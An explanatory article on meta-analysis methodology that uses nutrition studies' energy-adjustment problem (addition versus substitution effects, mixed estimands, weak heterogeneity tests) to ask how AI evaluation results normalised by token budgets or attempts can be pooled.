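# Pooling AI evaluation results that were normalised differently: does the guidance for meta-analysis apply?

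## Estimates, the quantities they estimate, and how results are pooled

Meta-analysis is the statistical combination of results from two or more separate studies. It is widely used in medicine. When twenty trials have tested the same drug, a meta-analysis combines their results into one weighted average, the *pooled estimate*, which is usually more precise than the result of any single trial. The average is useful only if the trials measured the same thing. Nutrition researchers have found that their studies often measure different things, because some adjust for total energy intake and others do not. Published evaluations of artificial intelligence (AI) differ in a similar way. For example, one team might let a model work on a task ten times as long as another team does, or count a success on any of a hundred tries where the other team allows one. This section introduces the statistics and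 vocabulary needed to judge whether the nutrition researchers' remedies help with such results.

### Estimates and estimands

The number a study produces is an *estimate*, and the exact quantity the researchers were trying to measure is the *estimand*. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024), a primer for medical trials, also defines the *estimator*, the statistical method that produces the estimate. Chance or a bad method can make an estimate wrong, but two correct estimates can also differ if the studies have different estimands.

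Suppose two schools study "the effect of an extra weekly hour of maths" on pupils' average mark across all subjects. School A keeps its pupils an hour longer and leaves the rest of the timetable alone, and the average mark rises by 3 points. School B cannot lengthen the week, so it takes the hour from music. Its pupils gain in maths, lose a little in music, and end up 1 point higher on average. Both results can be correct, because the schools estimated different quantities. School A estimated an *addition effect*, the effect of more of one component with the rest unchanged, so that the total rises. School B estimated a *substitution effect*, the effect of more of one component and less of another, with the total unchanged. *Meta-analyses of dietary exposures must consider energy adjustment* (Ortega, Tennant and colleagues, 2025) uses both terms for diets. The *total* here is hours at school;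 in a diet study it is energy eaten, and in an AI evaluation it may be text generated or attempts made. A head teacher needs School A's estimate if the school can pay for longer days, and School B's otherwise.

The same ambiguity arises in real trials. Kahan and colleagues describe one that compares two ways of giving fluid to patients during emergency bowel surgery. Surgeons cancel some operations after patients have been assigned to a group, so the estimand could be the effect in everyone assigned or only in those who have surgery. The fluid method cannot affect patients who don't have surgery, so including them moves the result towards zero. Similarly, *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* points out that "the effect of marriage" on heart disease can mean the effect of the wedding or that of the years of shared life after it.

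### Adjustment, confounders and mediators

The two schools fixed or changed the total by design. Researchers who can only observe have to do it afterwards, in the analysis. *Adjustment* means holding another variable fixed in this way, usually by adding it to a regression:

outcome = b₀ + b₁ × exposure + b₂ × Z + error

Here b₁ is the expected difference in outcome between two people who differ by one unit of exposure and have the same Z. Without Z in the equation, the two people need not have the same Z, so b₁ may be a different quantity.

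Whether Z belongs in the equation depends on its causal relationship to the exposure and the outcome. A *confounder* influences both. Age, for example, affects how likely people are to smoke and, separately, how likely they are to get cancer, so if an analysis leaves out age, its estimate of smoking's effect will include some of age's effect. A *mediator* is something the exposure changes and that in turn changes the outcome. Adjusting for a mediator removes the part of the exposure's effect that runs through it.

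Adjusting for a mediator can bias an estimate substantially. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, simulated data on women's education and breast cancer, with smoking as a mediator. In the simulation, education lowers the risk of cancer by reducing smoking but raises it through all the other paths combined. Without adjustment for smoking, more educated women had a risk 2 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 0 to 3). With adjustment, the difference was 13 points (11 to 14), because the analysis no longer counted the reduction in risk through smoking. Smit and colleagues show that this error can inflate an effect or reverse its sign, depending on the directions of the paths, as well as shrink it, which is what epidemiologists commonly expect.

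The 13 points are a bad estimate of education's overall effect. They would be a reasonable estimate of its effect other than through smoking, if some further assumptions held. The choice of adjustment variables is therefore partly a choice of estimand, and studies on the same topic rarely adjust for the same variables. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* gives the example of one study that reports the link between smoking and cancer adjusted for age and another that reports it adjusted for sex.

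### How a meta-analysis combines studies

*Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) describes the two-stage procedure in the handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of health evidence. In the first stage, the reviewer reduces each study to one result, in the same form for every study, and its standard error (roughly, how far the result would move by chance if the researchers repeated the study).

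A teaching example in Cochrane's *Introduction to meta analysis* uses seven small trials of coffee and headache. In the largest, 19 of 68 people (28%) who drank caffeinated coffee had a headache, compared with 9 of 64 (14%) who drank decaffeinated, a risk ratio of about 2. In the smallest, 3 of 15 people who drank caffeinated coffee had a headache, compared with 1 of 17 who drank decaffeinated, a risk ratio of 3.4.

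The second stage is a weighted average. Write Yᵢ for the result of study i and SEᵢ for its standard error. Then

pooled estimate = Σ(Yᵢ × Wᵢ) / ΣWᵢ, where Wᵢ = 1 / SEᵢ²

These are *inverse-variance weights*, and they make the pooled estimate as precise as possible. In the coffee example the largest trial gets 26.4% of the weight and the smallest 2.9%, so the striking ratio of 3.4 hardly matters. (For ratios, the software averages logarithms and converts back.)

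A *fixed-effect* model uses these weights unchanged. The usual justification is that every study estimates the same quantity and the results differ only by chance. A *random-effects* model assumes instead that the studies estimate different but related effects, scattered around a mean with variance τ², usually in a normal distribution. Training slides from Cochrane (2022) give each study's weight as 1 / (SEᵢ² + τ²). Because τ² is the same for every study, adding it makes the weights more equal, so small studies count for relatively more. The pooled result now estimates the mean of these effects, which may not equal the effect in any study population.

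*Heterogeneity* is variation between results beyond what chance would produce. The standard test starts from Cochran's Q:

Q = ΣWᵢ × (Yᵢ − M)²

M is the fixed-effect pooled estimate and the Wᵢ are the inverse-variance weights. With k studies and nothing but chance at work, Q should come out near k − 1, and a much larger value is evidence of heterogeneity. I² turns this into a percentage:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q × 100%, or zero if that is negative

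I² is the share of the variability in the results that comes from heterogeneity rather than chance. Deeks and colleagues give a rough guide in which 0% to 40% might not be important and 75% to 100% is considerable, though they warn against fixed thresholds.

To pool the two schools, suppose School A's 3 points have a standard error of 0.5 and School B's 1 point, from fewer pupils, has a standard error of 1. The weights are then 4 and 1, and the fixed-effect estimate is (3 × 4 + 1 × 1) / 5 = 2.6 points. Q is 3.2, where chance alone would give about 1, so I² is 69%. The simplest random-effects method estimates τ² as 1.375, which changes the weights to about 0.62 and 0.42 and lowers the pooled estimate to 2.2. Adding an hour of maths gives 3 points and swapping one gives 1, so each pooled figure is a blend of two different effects, in proportions set by how many pupils each school happened to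 enrol and which model the reviewer chose. The I² of 69% shows that the schools' results differ, but not why.

### The vocabulary of AI evaluation

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, reads and writes text in *tokens*, short chunks that are often a word or part of one. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The *harness* is the software that gives the model tasks and tools, stops it and scores it. Evaluators do not all use these terms the same way. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), has no single word for the harness. It uses "evaluation framework" for the software that sends the queries and logs the results, and "scaffold" for the software that manages the calls and tools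 of an *agent* (a model that works through a task in a loop, using tools).

*Inference compute* is the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Evaluators usually count it in tokens. A *token budget* is the largest number of tokens a model may use on a task before the evaluation stops it. Evaluators must also choose which tokens to count. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), count the tokens a model reads, writes and uses in intermediate reasoning, but not those of any second model that grades the answers. Other evaluators state their limits in output tokens, turns or clock time. To put two such benchmarks on their own scale, McFadyen and colleagues had to measure how many tokens their own runs had used by the point at which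 the published limit would have stopped them.

Safety testers often report an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that a system complied with, according to a human or automatic judge. A *one-shot* rate is based on one attempt per request. In a *best-of-K* rate, a request counts as a success if at least one of K attempts succeeds. *Item-level data*, the counterpart of individual participant data in medicine, are the outcomes of each task, prompt or attempt. Most publications report only the averages.

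AI scores have estimands too, and evaluators seldom state them. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes two that the same percentage can estimate: accuracy on the questions in the benchmark, and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The two point estimates tend to be close, but the second is more uncertain, so one model can be significantly better than another on the benchmark and not on the wider population. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem of mismatched estimands with an imaginary clinical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. They write that no reasonable medical study would do this, and find that comparisons of attack success rates commonly do the equivalent.

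### Capping, dividing and adjusting

An evaluator who knows that results depend on a total can respond in three ways. For example, suppose two imaginary models attempt the same 100 tasks, with a budget of 1 million tokens per task. Model A solves 50 tasks and uses 20 million tokens in all, while Model B solves 60 and uses 60 million.

The budget is a *cap*. The score is the share of tasks solved within it, and B leads by 60 to 50. A cap does not make usage equal, and B used three times as much as A while both stayed within it. The estimand also depends on the cap. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how long a cybersecurity task could be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's chance of completing it fell below 80%. For one recent model, that length was about 40 minutes with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with a cap of 50 million.

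*Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, caps the money spent on each run without telling the agents about the cap. The same runs can therefore be used to determine how the agents would have scored under any smaller cap. This would be less reliable if the agents knew their budget, since they might pace themselves.

*Dividing* gives a rate. A used 400,000 tokens per solved task and B used 1 million, so A now leads. *Beyond Success Rate* includes a rate of this kind, cost per solved question, and *Token Arena* (2026) compares services that run AI models by how efficiently they turn energy into correct answers. Rates are useful to a buyer with many similar tasks. They do not compare the models at the same total number of tokens, and they are little help in predicting how A would score with B's 60 million tokens, because tripling A's tokens cannot triple its score of 50 out of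 100.

To *adjust*, the evaluator fits a regression across the individual tasks:

success = b₀ + b₁ × (1 for model B, 0 for model A) + b₂ × tokens used + error

The coefficient b₁ compares the models on runs that used the same number of tokens. Estimating it requires item-level data, not just the four totals above, and it could favour either model. If B solves more tasks because it works on them for longer, then token use is a mediator, and adjusting for it removes a real advantage of B. Hard tasks also tend to produce both long runs and failures, so b₂ can be negative even where extra tokens help. A cap is easier to interpret because the evaluator sets the same one for both models before the run.

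From one set of runs, an evaluator can truthfully report that B is better, that A is better, or something else if the regression includes tokens. A reader who finds two of these figures in separate publications has the head teacher's problem, but with less information. Can a reader tell from what the evaluators published that two AI results rest on different totals, and can anyone then make the results comparable?

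## Diet studies that adjust for total energy intake

Nutrition researchers have had to ask both questions about their studies, where the total is the energy a person eats. Diet experiments are hard to run for long enough to see heart disease develop, so most of the evidence is observational. Researchers record what people eat, wait some years and see who falls ill. People who eat more of one food tend to eat more of everything, so researchers usually adjust for total energy intake, which also changes the estimand.

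### Why researchers adjust for energy

*Learn More about Energy Adjustment*, a primer from the US National Cancer Institute's Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program, gives two reasons to adjust for total energy intake. First, energy needs depend on body size, metabolism and physical activity. A tall labourer eats more of nearly everything than a small office worker, so the difference in their fat intake partly reflects differences in body size and activity. Second, people misreport what they eat. If they understate most foods to a similar degree, adjusting for reported total energy cancels some of the error. That assumption is imperfect, since people seem to understate unhealthy foods more than healthy ones.

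Willett, Howe and Kushi (1997) made the classic case for this adjustment in *Adjustment for total energy intake in epidemiologic studies*. They warned that a researcher who ignores total energy intake can miss a link between a nutrient and a disease, or get its direction wrong.

Adjusting for total energy intake can reverse even a simple comparison. *Dietary Patterns, Food-Group Profiles, and Nutritional Characteristics in a Diverse Cohort*, a study of young adults at a UK university, found that men ate more fat than women in absolute terms, because they ate more food, but less fat at the same total energy.

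### How adjustment changes the estimand

Write X for the energy a person gets from the food of interest, R for the remaining energy, and T for the total, so that T = X + R. Suppose the outcome Y depends on the two parts like this (leaving out the constant and the error):

Y = aX + bR

Here a is the change in Y when X rises by one unit and R stays where it is. The total rises by one unit too, so a is an addition effect. But R is the same thing as T − X, and putting that into the equation gives

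Y = aX + b(T − X) = (a − b)X + bT

Both equations predict the same Y for every person, but the coefficient on X changes from a to a − b. When T is fixed, a person can eat one more unit of X only by eating one unit less of something else, so a − b is the effect of substituting X for other food. The coefficient on T is also easy to misread. It equals b, the effect of eating one more unit of other food, because when X is fixed, T can increase only if R does.

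The two effects can have opposite signs. If a is 1 and b is 3, eating more of the food raises Y by 1, but eating it in place of other food lowers Y by 2.

Berrie, Arnold and colleagues (2022) explain the same result with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects, in *Depicting deterministic variables within directed acyclic graphs (DAGs)*. The arrows run from carbohydrate, protein and fat to total energy, because the parts completely determine the total. Total energy is therefore a *collider*, a variable with several causes, and holding a collider fixed makes its causes depend on one another. So no study, however large, can estimate the addition effect of one part while holding the total fixed. Sometimes the total cannot change at all. A day has 24 hours, so a study of sleep and exercise can only estimate substitution effects, much as School B could only swap maths for music.

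Tomova, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Adjustment for energy intake in nutritional research*, put numbers on this with simulated data, where the true effects are known. They generated 100,000 data sets of 1,000 imaginary people, each with intakes of seven macronutrients and a fasting blood glucose level. In the simulation, an extra 100 kcal of sugars raises glucose by 5.0 mg/dL if the rest of the diet stays the same. The other six nutrients raise it by 3.0 on average, so 100 kcal of sugars in place of 100 kcal of everything else raises it by 2.0. (They chose the values to make the point clearly, and the values are no guide to what sugar does to real people.)

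For example, if one person eats 400 kcal of sugars and 1,600 kcal of other food, a second who eats 500 and 1,600 kcal should have glucose 5.0 mg/dL higher than the first, and a third who eats 500 and 1,500 kcal should have glucose 2.0 mg/dL higher than the first. A researcher who compares people who eat the same amount of other food reports 5.0, and one who compares people with the same total intake reports 2.0.

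Now suppose a reviewer finds studies of both kinds and averages them. If each kind gets half the weight, the pooled estimate is 3.5. If the addition studies get three times the weight of the substitution studies, it is 4.25, and with the weights reversed it is 2.75. In general,

pooled estimate = 2.0 + 3.0p

where p is the addition studies' share of the weight. Larger studies would not help, since the pooled estimate would only settle more firmly on whatever value the mix of methods dictates. The figure of 3.5 does correspond to something: it is the effect of eating 100 kcal more sugars and 50 kcal less of everything else. But no study asked about that diet, and the 50 would become some other number if one more team had adjusted for total energy.

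### The models researchers use

Nutrition researchers have several standard ways to adjust for total energy intake. Tomova and colleagues applied each one to the simulated data twice. The second time, they added an unmeasured variable that affects intake of every nutrient, as appetite or body size might.

| Model | Variables in the regression | What the result for sugars estimates | True value | Estimate without the shared cause | Estimate with the shared cause |
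| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unadjusted | sugars | addition effect | 5.00 | 5.00 | 8.22 |
| Energy partition | sugars, remaining energy | addition effect | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.49 |
| Standard | sugars, total energy | substitution for the average of all other nutrients | 2.00 | 1.94 | 2.28 |
| Residual | the part of sugar intake that total energy does not predict | same as the standard model | 2.00 | 1.94 | 2.28 |
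| Nutrient density | sugars as a percentage of total energy | unclear | 0.40 per 1% | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Multivariable nutrient density | the same percentage, total energy | roughly the substitution effect, per 1% of energy | 0.40 per 1% | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| All-components | every nutrient separately | addition effect, or substitution effect by subtraction | 5.00 or 2.00 | 5.00 or 2.00 | 5.00 or 2.00 |

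The energy partition model is the first equation above, with X and R, and the standard model is the second, with X and T. In the residual model, the researcher predicts each person's sugar intake from their total energy intake, then uses the difference between actual and predicted intake as the exposure. Someone with a residual of +50 kcal eats 50 kcal more sugars than is typical for a person with that total. The residual model produces the same coefficient as the standard model.

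The shared cause explains the 8.22 in the first row. People who eat a lot of sugar also eat more of the other nutrients, which raise glucose too, so the unadjusted estimate for sugar includes their effect. Ortega and colleagues, in their list of models, interpret the unadjusted coefficient as the effect of eating more of a food plus whatever people typically eat with it, which may be of interest. Adjusting for total energy lowers the estimate from 8.22 to 2.28, but only about half of that fall comes from removing confounding. The rest comes from the change from an addition effect to a substitution effect. A researcher who overlooked that change could easily conclude that confounding accounted for nearly three quarters of the original figure. The energy partition model removes most of the confounding without changing the estimand.

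Even the standard model's estimate is slightly off, at 1.94 instead of the true 2.00. The model uses a single total for seven nutrients with different effects, and Berrie and colleagues note that the effect of such a summary variable is weighted towards the parts that vary most between people. The all-components model avoids this by including every nutrient separately, but it has more coefficients to estimate, and Tomova and colleagues say few researchers use it.

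The *leave-one-out* model is a way to ask about a particular swap. Suppose there are three nutrients with effects b₁, b₂ and b₃. The researcher enters the total, the first nutrient and the third, and leaves out the second. Since X₂ = T − X₁ − X₃,

Y = (b₁ − b₂)X₁ + (b₃ − b₂)X₃ + b₂T

The coefficient on X₁ is now the effect of replacing the second nutrient with the first. To interpret it, a reader has to know which nutrients the regression leaves out as well as which it includes.

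*Theory and performance of substitution models for estimating relative causal effects* (Tomova, Gilthorpe and Tennant, 2022) reports a separate simulation of such swaps. The true effect of 100 kcal of sugars was 3.20 mg/dL when they replaced protein, 2.50 mg/dL when they replaced a mix of protein, fat and fibre, and 1.75 mg/dL when they replaced everything else. A paper could describe any of the three as "adjusted for energy". Researchers who adjust for total energy, then add carbohydrate and alcohol because these seem to be important confounders, estimate the effect of sugars in place of protein, fat and fibre, even if they did not intend to.

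So a reviewer who wants only substitution effects still has to ask which substitution. If a study reports all the separate coefficients, the reviewer can work out any of them by subtraction. The precision of the difference takes a little more information, because

variance of (b₁ − b₂) = variance of b₁ + variance of b₂ − 2 × covariance of b₁ and b₂

and papers seldom print covariances. *Substituting animal-based with plant-based foods*, a review of evidence on such swaps, recommends that authors publish every component's estimate with the variances and covariances, so that later meta-analyses can use them.

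### Why dividing by the total is hard to interpret

The nutrient density model replaces sugar intake with sugar's share of total energy. This does not control for total energy, because the share can change when a person eats a different amount of sugar, of other foods, or of both. *Dietary factors and MRI-Defined synovial inflammation progression in knee osteoarthritis*, a recent study, nevertheless does not adjust percentages any further, on the grounds that they "inherently control for total energy scale".

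Take the person who eats 400 kcal of sugars out of 2,000, a share of 20%, and use the effects from the first simulation. This person could reach 25% by

- eating 133 kcal more sugars and changing nothing else, which raises glucose by 6.7 mg/dL
- swapping 100 kcal of other food for sugars, which raises it by 2.0
- eating 400 kcal less of other food and no more sugars, which lowers it by 12.

The exposure rises by five percentage points in each case. A regression on the share alone mixes these cases in proportions that depend on how total intake varies in the sample. Berrie and colleagues describe the result as a mixture of the numerator's effect and the inverse of the denominator's. In the simulation, the density model gave an estimate of 0.14 mg/dL per 1% of energy, with a 95% simulation interval of −0.11 to 0.40, while the true substitution effect was 0.40.

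Adding total energy to the regression as a separate variable largely solves the problem. With the total fixed, the share can rise only through a swap, and the estimate came to 0.35. Willett and colleagues already listed this version among the available methods in 1997. (With the shared cause present, the density model gave 0.47, which is closer to the truth than 0.14. Tomova and colleagues put that down to the direction the confounding happened to take.)

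The objection to ratios long predates nutritional epidemiology. Berrie and colleagues trace it to the statistician Karl Pearson, who warned in 1897 that two ratios with the same denominator will be correlated even if their numerators are unrelated. For example, some of the correlation between income per head and carbon emissions per head arises because both are divided by population. Berrie and colleagues say that a researcher who wants to remove the influence of a total should usually include it in the regression rather than divide by it.

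### How much the choice changes the numbers

The algebra works only if the parts and the total are in the same units. Researchers often measure foods in grams or portions and total energy in calories, so the parts don't add up to the total. Tomova, Gilthorpe and Tennant simulated the effect of eating meat in place of fish. The estimate was 4.81 mg/dL per 100 g with everything in grams, but −0.94 with the foods in grams and the total in calories. They could find no consistent meaning for estimates from mixed units and advise caution with them.

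Simulations can exaggerate a problem because researchers choose the effects. *Food Substitution Modeling Approaches* (Roosdorp, Fridén and colleagues, 2026) tried 18 specifications on real data from 1,063 Swedish men aged about 70, of whom 723 died during 20 years of follow-up. One comparison was between the quarter of men who drank the most ordinary (non-fermented) milk and the quarter who drank the least. The hazard ratio, which compares death rates, was 1.18 with milk in grams and total intake in calories, 1.12 with both in grams, and 1.00 with both in calories. The estimates therefore range from higher mortality to no difference depending on the units, although the confidence intervals overlap widely. Some of this variation may come from the grouping, because a man who drinks a lot of skimmed milk ranks higher by weight than by calories.

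The other comparisons hardly changed. When Roosdorp and colleagues specified the food being replaced, and estimated the ratio for fermented milk in place of ordinary milk, all six versions gave values between 0.80 and 0.87. One cohort and two kinds of milk are not enough to show how often mismatched adjustment matters, and less similar foods might well show larger gaps. But a reviewer who finds two estimands in a set of studies should not assume that the pooled number is badly off, because it may be nearly right even if it has no clear interpretation.

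The 2021 simulation paper caused some disagreement. Willett, Stampfer and Tobias (2022) commented on it in a letter to the journal, and Tomova's *Reply to DK Tobias et al* acknowledged that some of the paper's conclusions contrast with earlier recommendations. Tobias later joined Tomova as an author of the Ortega audit, so people from both sides have at least endorsed the same warning about pooling.

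Randomised trials have a similar difficulty, because researchers choose what the control group eats and their choices differ. In *Is this food healthy?*, López-Moreno and López-Gil (2026) describe a meta-analysis which concluded that eating half a serving or more of red meat a day has no significant effect on blood lipids or blood pressure. Depending on the trial, the alternative to red meat included shortbread and sugar-coated chocolates, chicken with added butter, or tofu. An average near zero could combine a benefit over shortbread with a harm relative to tofu. López-Moreno and López-Gil recommend pooling only trials with similar alternatives. When there are enough otherwise comparable trials, they suggest *network meta-analysis*, which uses one model to estimate the effect against each alternative separately.

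### An audit of eight meta-analyses

Ortega and colleagues examined whether published meta-analyses take any of this into account. They searched four databases for meta-analyses of observational studies on saturated fat or fish and new cases of cardiovascular disease. Of the 2,929 records they found, 24 qualified, 8 on saturated fat and 16 on fish. From each group they took the two most cited and the two most recent as of late 2023, to cover both influential work and current practice. The four chosen for their citations had between 519 and 2,010 each.

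The eight meta-analyses drew on 82 usable studies, 34 of saturated fat and 48 of fish. Pairs of reviewers extracted 144 adjusted statistical models from these studies, many of which reported more than one. They classified each model by what it estimates, whatever its authors had called it. A model counted as substitution if it adjusted for total energy, used a residual or expressed the food as a percentage of energy, and otherwise as addition.

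By this rule, 119 of the 144 models estimated substitution effects and 25 estimated addition effects. The original researchers recognised 16 of the 119 as substitutions and described 7 as if they were additions. For the other 96, they wrote of an "association" or reported only whether the result was statistically significant. They gave a reason for adjusting for energy in 22 of the 144 models, all of saturated fat. In 14 of these they wanted a substitution at equal calories, and in the other 8 the reason was that total energy is a potential confounder. Only one of the 82 studies had a substitution as its stated aim.

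Many of the substitutions were also hard to interpret individually. Of the 119 models, 99 mixed units across dietary variables and only 13 used the same unit for all of them. Nine models included total energy in bands rather than as an amount. This holds energy only partly fixed, so the result is something between an addition effect and a substitution effect.

The reviewers who pooled these studies had to choose one result from each, and they rarely considered energy adjustment when choosing. Four of the eight meta-analyses used the "most adjusted" result. One preferred unadjusted results, one avoided models that included mediators, and one did not explain its choice. The eighth considered energy adjustment, but only for a secondary analysis of particular swaps. That analysis covered the swap of saturated fat for carbohydrate but had to leave out polyunsaturated fat because too few studies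 had published usable results. None of the eight discussed the possibility that its main result combined addition and substitution effects, though three mentioned that energy adjustment can turn a result into a substitution effect.

The seemingly cautious "most adjusted" rule pools substitution effects from the studies that report them with addition effects from the rest, so the mix depends on which models the original authors chose to report. The rule also favours models that adjust for mediators, the mistake that Smit and colleagues simulated.

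The rule allows reviewers to pool estimates of different effects. In the fish studies, the pooled estimates included the effects of adding fish to the diet, eating fish in place of a mix of everything else except alcohol, and eating fish in place of meat, eggs and pulses.

Ortega and colleagues call their sample illustrative. Eight meta-analyses on two foods and one disease cannot show how common these problems are in nutrition research as a whole. For saturated fat, 59 of 63 models estimated substitution effects, so few addition effects were mixed in, and the main problem is that the substitutions differ from one another. But for fish the split was 60 to 21, enough to shift an average noticeably if the two effects are far apart.

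The 119 include 8 models that used a percentage of energy without adjusting for the total. Those 8 do not estimate a clean substitution effect, so 111 is the firmer figure. The 144 are all the adjusted models in the studies, but a meta-analysis takes one result per study, so the ratio of 119 to 25 is not the ratio in any pooled estimate. The audit by Ortega and colleagues is good evidence that reviewers overlook the estimand, but it did not recalculate the eight pooled results, so it does not show how much the published conclusions would change if reviewers took the estimand into account.

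Existing guidance does little to encourage authors to improve their practice. STROBE-nut, the reporting guideline for observational nutrition studies, does not recommend justifying the energy adjustment. Some newer reviews do consider the adjustment. *Association Between Dietary Total Fat and Cholesterol Intake and Pancreatic Cancer Risk*, for instance, compares studies that adjusted for energy with studies that did not.

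### The checks

Ortega and colleagues recommend that reviewers who can obtain the raw data analyse every study in the same way, which can avoid the problem altogether. For reviewers who can't, they offer five recommendations and a ten-item checklist. These come to nine checks when arranged in the order a reviewer would need them.

1. State the estimand before searching for studies. Say whether it is an addition or a substitution effect and, for a substitution, what the food replaces, in which population and over what period. One of their examples is the effect of replacing 200 g of meat a week with 200 g of fish on the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease in non-vegetarian southern Europeans.
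2. List in advance the analyses that would estimate it. Draw a causal diagram to decide which variables a study should adjust for and which are mediators that it should leave alone.
3. For every result, record what the researchers held fixed, including the other foods in the model.
4. Check that they held the total fully fixed, not just in bands, and that the parts and the total are in the same units.
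5. Flag any result that divides by the total without also adjusting for it.
6. Note the range of intakes that each study compared, and whether the change in question is possible for the people in it.
7. Decide beforehand what to do with results that fail checks 3 to 5: leave them out, or run the analysis with and without them.
8. Pool only estimates of similar quantities. If the studies are too dissimilar, describe them in words and do not calculate an average.
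9. Describe each result as the effect it estimates, such as "the effect of replacing 100 g of red meat with 100 g of poultry", and not as an unspecified "association". Discuss any differences between studies that the analysis could not examine.

Most of these questions take a reviewer only time to answer, as long as the original papers report enough. The eighth, which asks whether the estimands are similar, can rule out most of the evidence. Tomova and colleagues' version is stricter and would have reviewers pool only *identical* estimands. Nearly every study adjusts for its own selection of foods and therefore estimates a slightly different substitution, so a reviewer who insisted on identical estimands would often have one study left. The failed analysis of polyunsaturated fat shows how quickly a reviewer can run out of studies. Requiring "similar" estimands is more workable, but the checklist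 sets no threshold for similarity, so the reviewer has to judge whether fish in place of meat is close enough to fish in place of meat, eggs and pulses.

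## Statistical tests and corrections when studies adjusted differently

Q and I² often fail to reveal a difference between addition and substitution effects, even though such a difference should make results vary by more than chance would produce. A reviewer therefore can't rely on these statistics alone to judge whether two estimands are similar enough to pool.

### Why heterogeneity tests miss mixed estimands

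Suppose one study estimates an addition effect of 5.0 and another a substitution effect of 2.0, the true values in the first sugar simulation. If each has a standard error of 1.5, the pooled estimate is 3.5 and each result lies 1.5 away from it:

Q = (1.5 / 1.5)² + (1.5 / 1.5)² = 2.0, so I² = (2.0 − 1) / 2.0 = 50%

If each has a standard error of 2.5 instead,

Q = (1.5 / 2.5)² + (1.5 / 2.5)² = 0.72, so I² = 0

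The estimands differ by as much as before, and only the precision has changed. Q is not statistically significant in either case (p = 0.16 and p = 0.40). If the true effects are 5.0 and 2.0, Q will be significant at the 5% level about 29% of the time when both studies have standard errors of 1.5, and about 14% of the time when both have standard errors of 2.5.

*Standard chi-squared test (Cochran test)*, a page in the guide to evidence reviews from JBI, an Australian research organisation, describes the test's power as very low in most cases. Deeks and colleagues warn that a non-significant result is not evidence that heterogeneity is absent, and note that some reviewers therefore use a 10% significance level. In the example, that level would raise the detection rates to only 41% and 22%.

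Even with twenty studies, the Q test can miss the difference between the two kinds. If there are ten of each, all with standard errors of 2.5, Q will average about 26, compared with 19 from chance alone. A Q of 26 has a p-value of about 0.12 and an I² of 27%, which is in the range that Deeks and colleagues say might not be important. The pooled estimate is fairly precise, at 3.5 with a 95% confidence interval of 2.4 to 4.6, but that interval excludes both 5.0 and 2.0, the only two effects that any of the studies estimate.

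I² can also be low because every study estimated the same wrong thing. If all twenty teams had adjusted for total energy, their results would agree, but a reviewer who wanted the addition effect would have consistent estimates of a different effect. Cochrane similarly notes, in its handbook chapter on non-randomised studies, that studies can agree because they share a bias. A high I², as with the two schools, does not identify the cause of the disagreement. The reviewer still has to read what each study held fixed. Several corrections are then available, and the better ones need more data.

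### Taking one kind of estimate from each study

The simplest correction uses only the published papers. The reviewer chooses an estimand, lists the adjustments that would estimate it, takes one matching result from each paper and leaves out papers that have none. If several results match, Ortega and colleagues recommend the one that adjusts for the most confounders in the reviewer's causal diagram and for no mediators. In the twenty-study example, keeping only the addition studies gives 5.0, with an interval of 3.5 to 6.5. The interval is wider than before, but the result now estimates an effect that might be useful to know.

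This works only if studies with the same kind of adjustment have the same estimand, which the label "adjusted for energy" does not guarantee.

The Cochrane Handbook's guidance on choosing among adjusted estimates is mainly about confounding. It tells reviewers to prefer adjusted results to unadjusted ones and, if a study reports several, to take the one with the least risk of bias from confounding. Reviewers should decide in advance which confounders matter, and not just copy the list from the studies under review, because researchers may measure only what earlier researchers measured. Another chapter, *Assessing risk of bias in a non-randomized study* (Sterne, Hernán and colleagues, 2024), adds that adjusting for anything the intervention could have affected may introduce bias.

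This is good advice for choosing between two estimates of the same quantity, but it can go wrong when they estimate different quantities. In the first sugar simulation, with the shared cause present, the unadjusted estimate was 8.22 and the estimate adjusted for total energy was 2.28. A reviewer who wanted the addition effect, which is 5.0, and found only these two estimates in a paper would choose 2.28 as the less confounded, but 2.28 estimates the substitution effect. In another part of the guidance, Sterne and colleagues ask reviewers to describe a *target trial*, the hypothetical randomised trial that an observational study is meant to imitate. This would help here because, to describe a target trial for sugar, the reviewer has to say what the comparison group eats.

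Sterne and colleagues explain that the evidence is also biased if researchers run several analyses, each adjusting for a different set of confounders, and choose which result to report by its p-value, size or direction. They know of little direct evidence on whether such selective reporting is more common in observational studies than in trials, but they find it hard to believe that it is less of a problem.

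There is better evidence that authors have many models to choose from. Becker and Wu (2007), in *The Synthesis of Regression Slopes in Meta-Analysis*, cite a count of the regressions run on two American education surveys. Twelve studies of one survey contained 92 different models of pupils' achievement, and eleven studies of the other contained 55. Nine of the 92 models included teachers' experience, and those nine used 122 other variables between them. These counts do not show that anyone chose dishonestly. But if authors tend to print whichever estimate is larger, most of the sugar studies would report the addition effect, and Q would not detect that half the estimates were missing. A reviewer's protocol cannot prevent this, because it limits only the reviewer's own choices.

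### Subgroups and meta-regression

A reviewer who does not want to discard half the studies can group them by adjustment strategy, pool each group separately and test whether the pooled estimates differ. In the twenty-study example, the estimates are 5.0 and 2.0, each with a standard error of 0.79. Their difference of 3.0 has a standard error of 1.12 (p = 0.007). The overall test did not detect this difference because it tests for any variation among the twenty results. The subgroup test is much more powerful because it tests for one specific difference, but the reviewer has to know which group each study belongs in.

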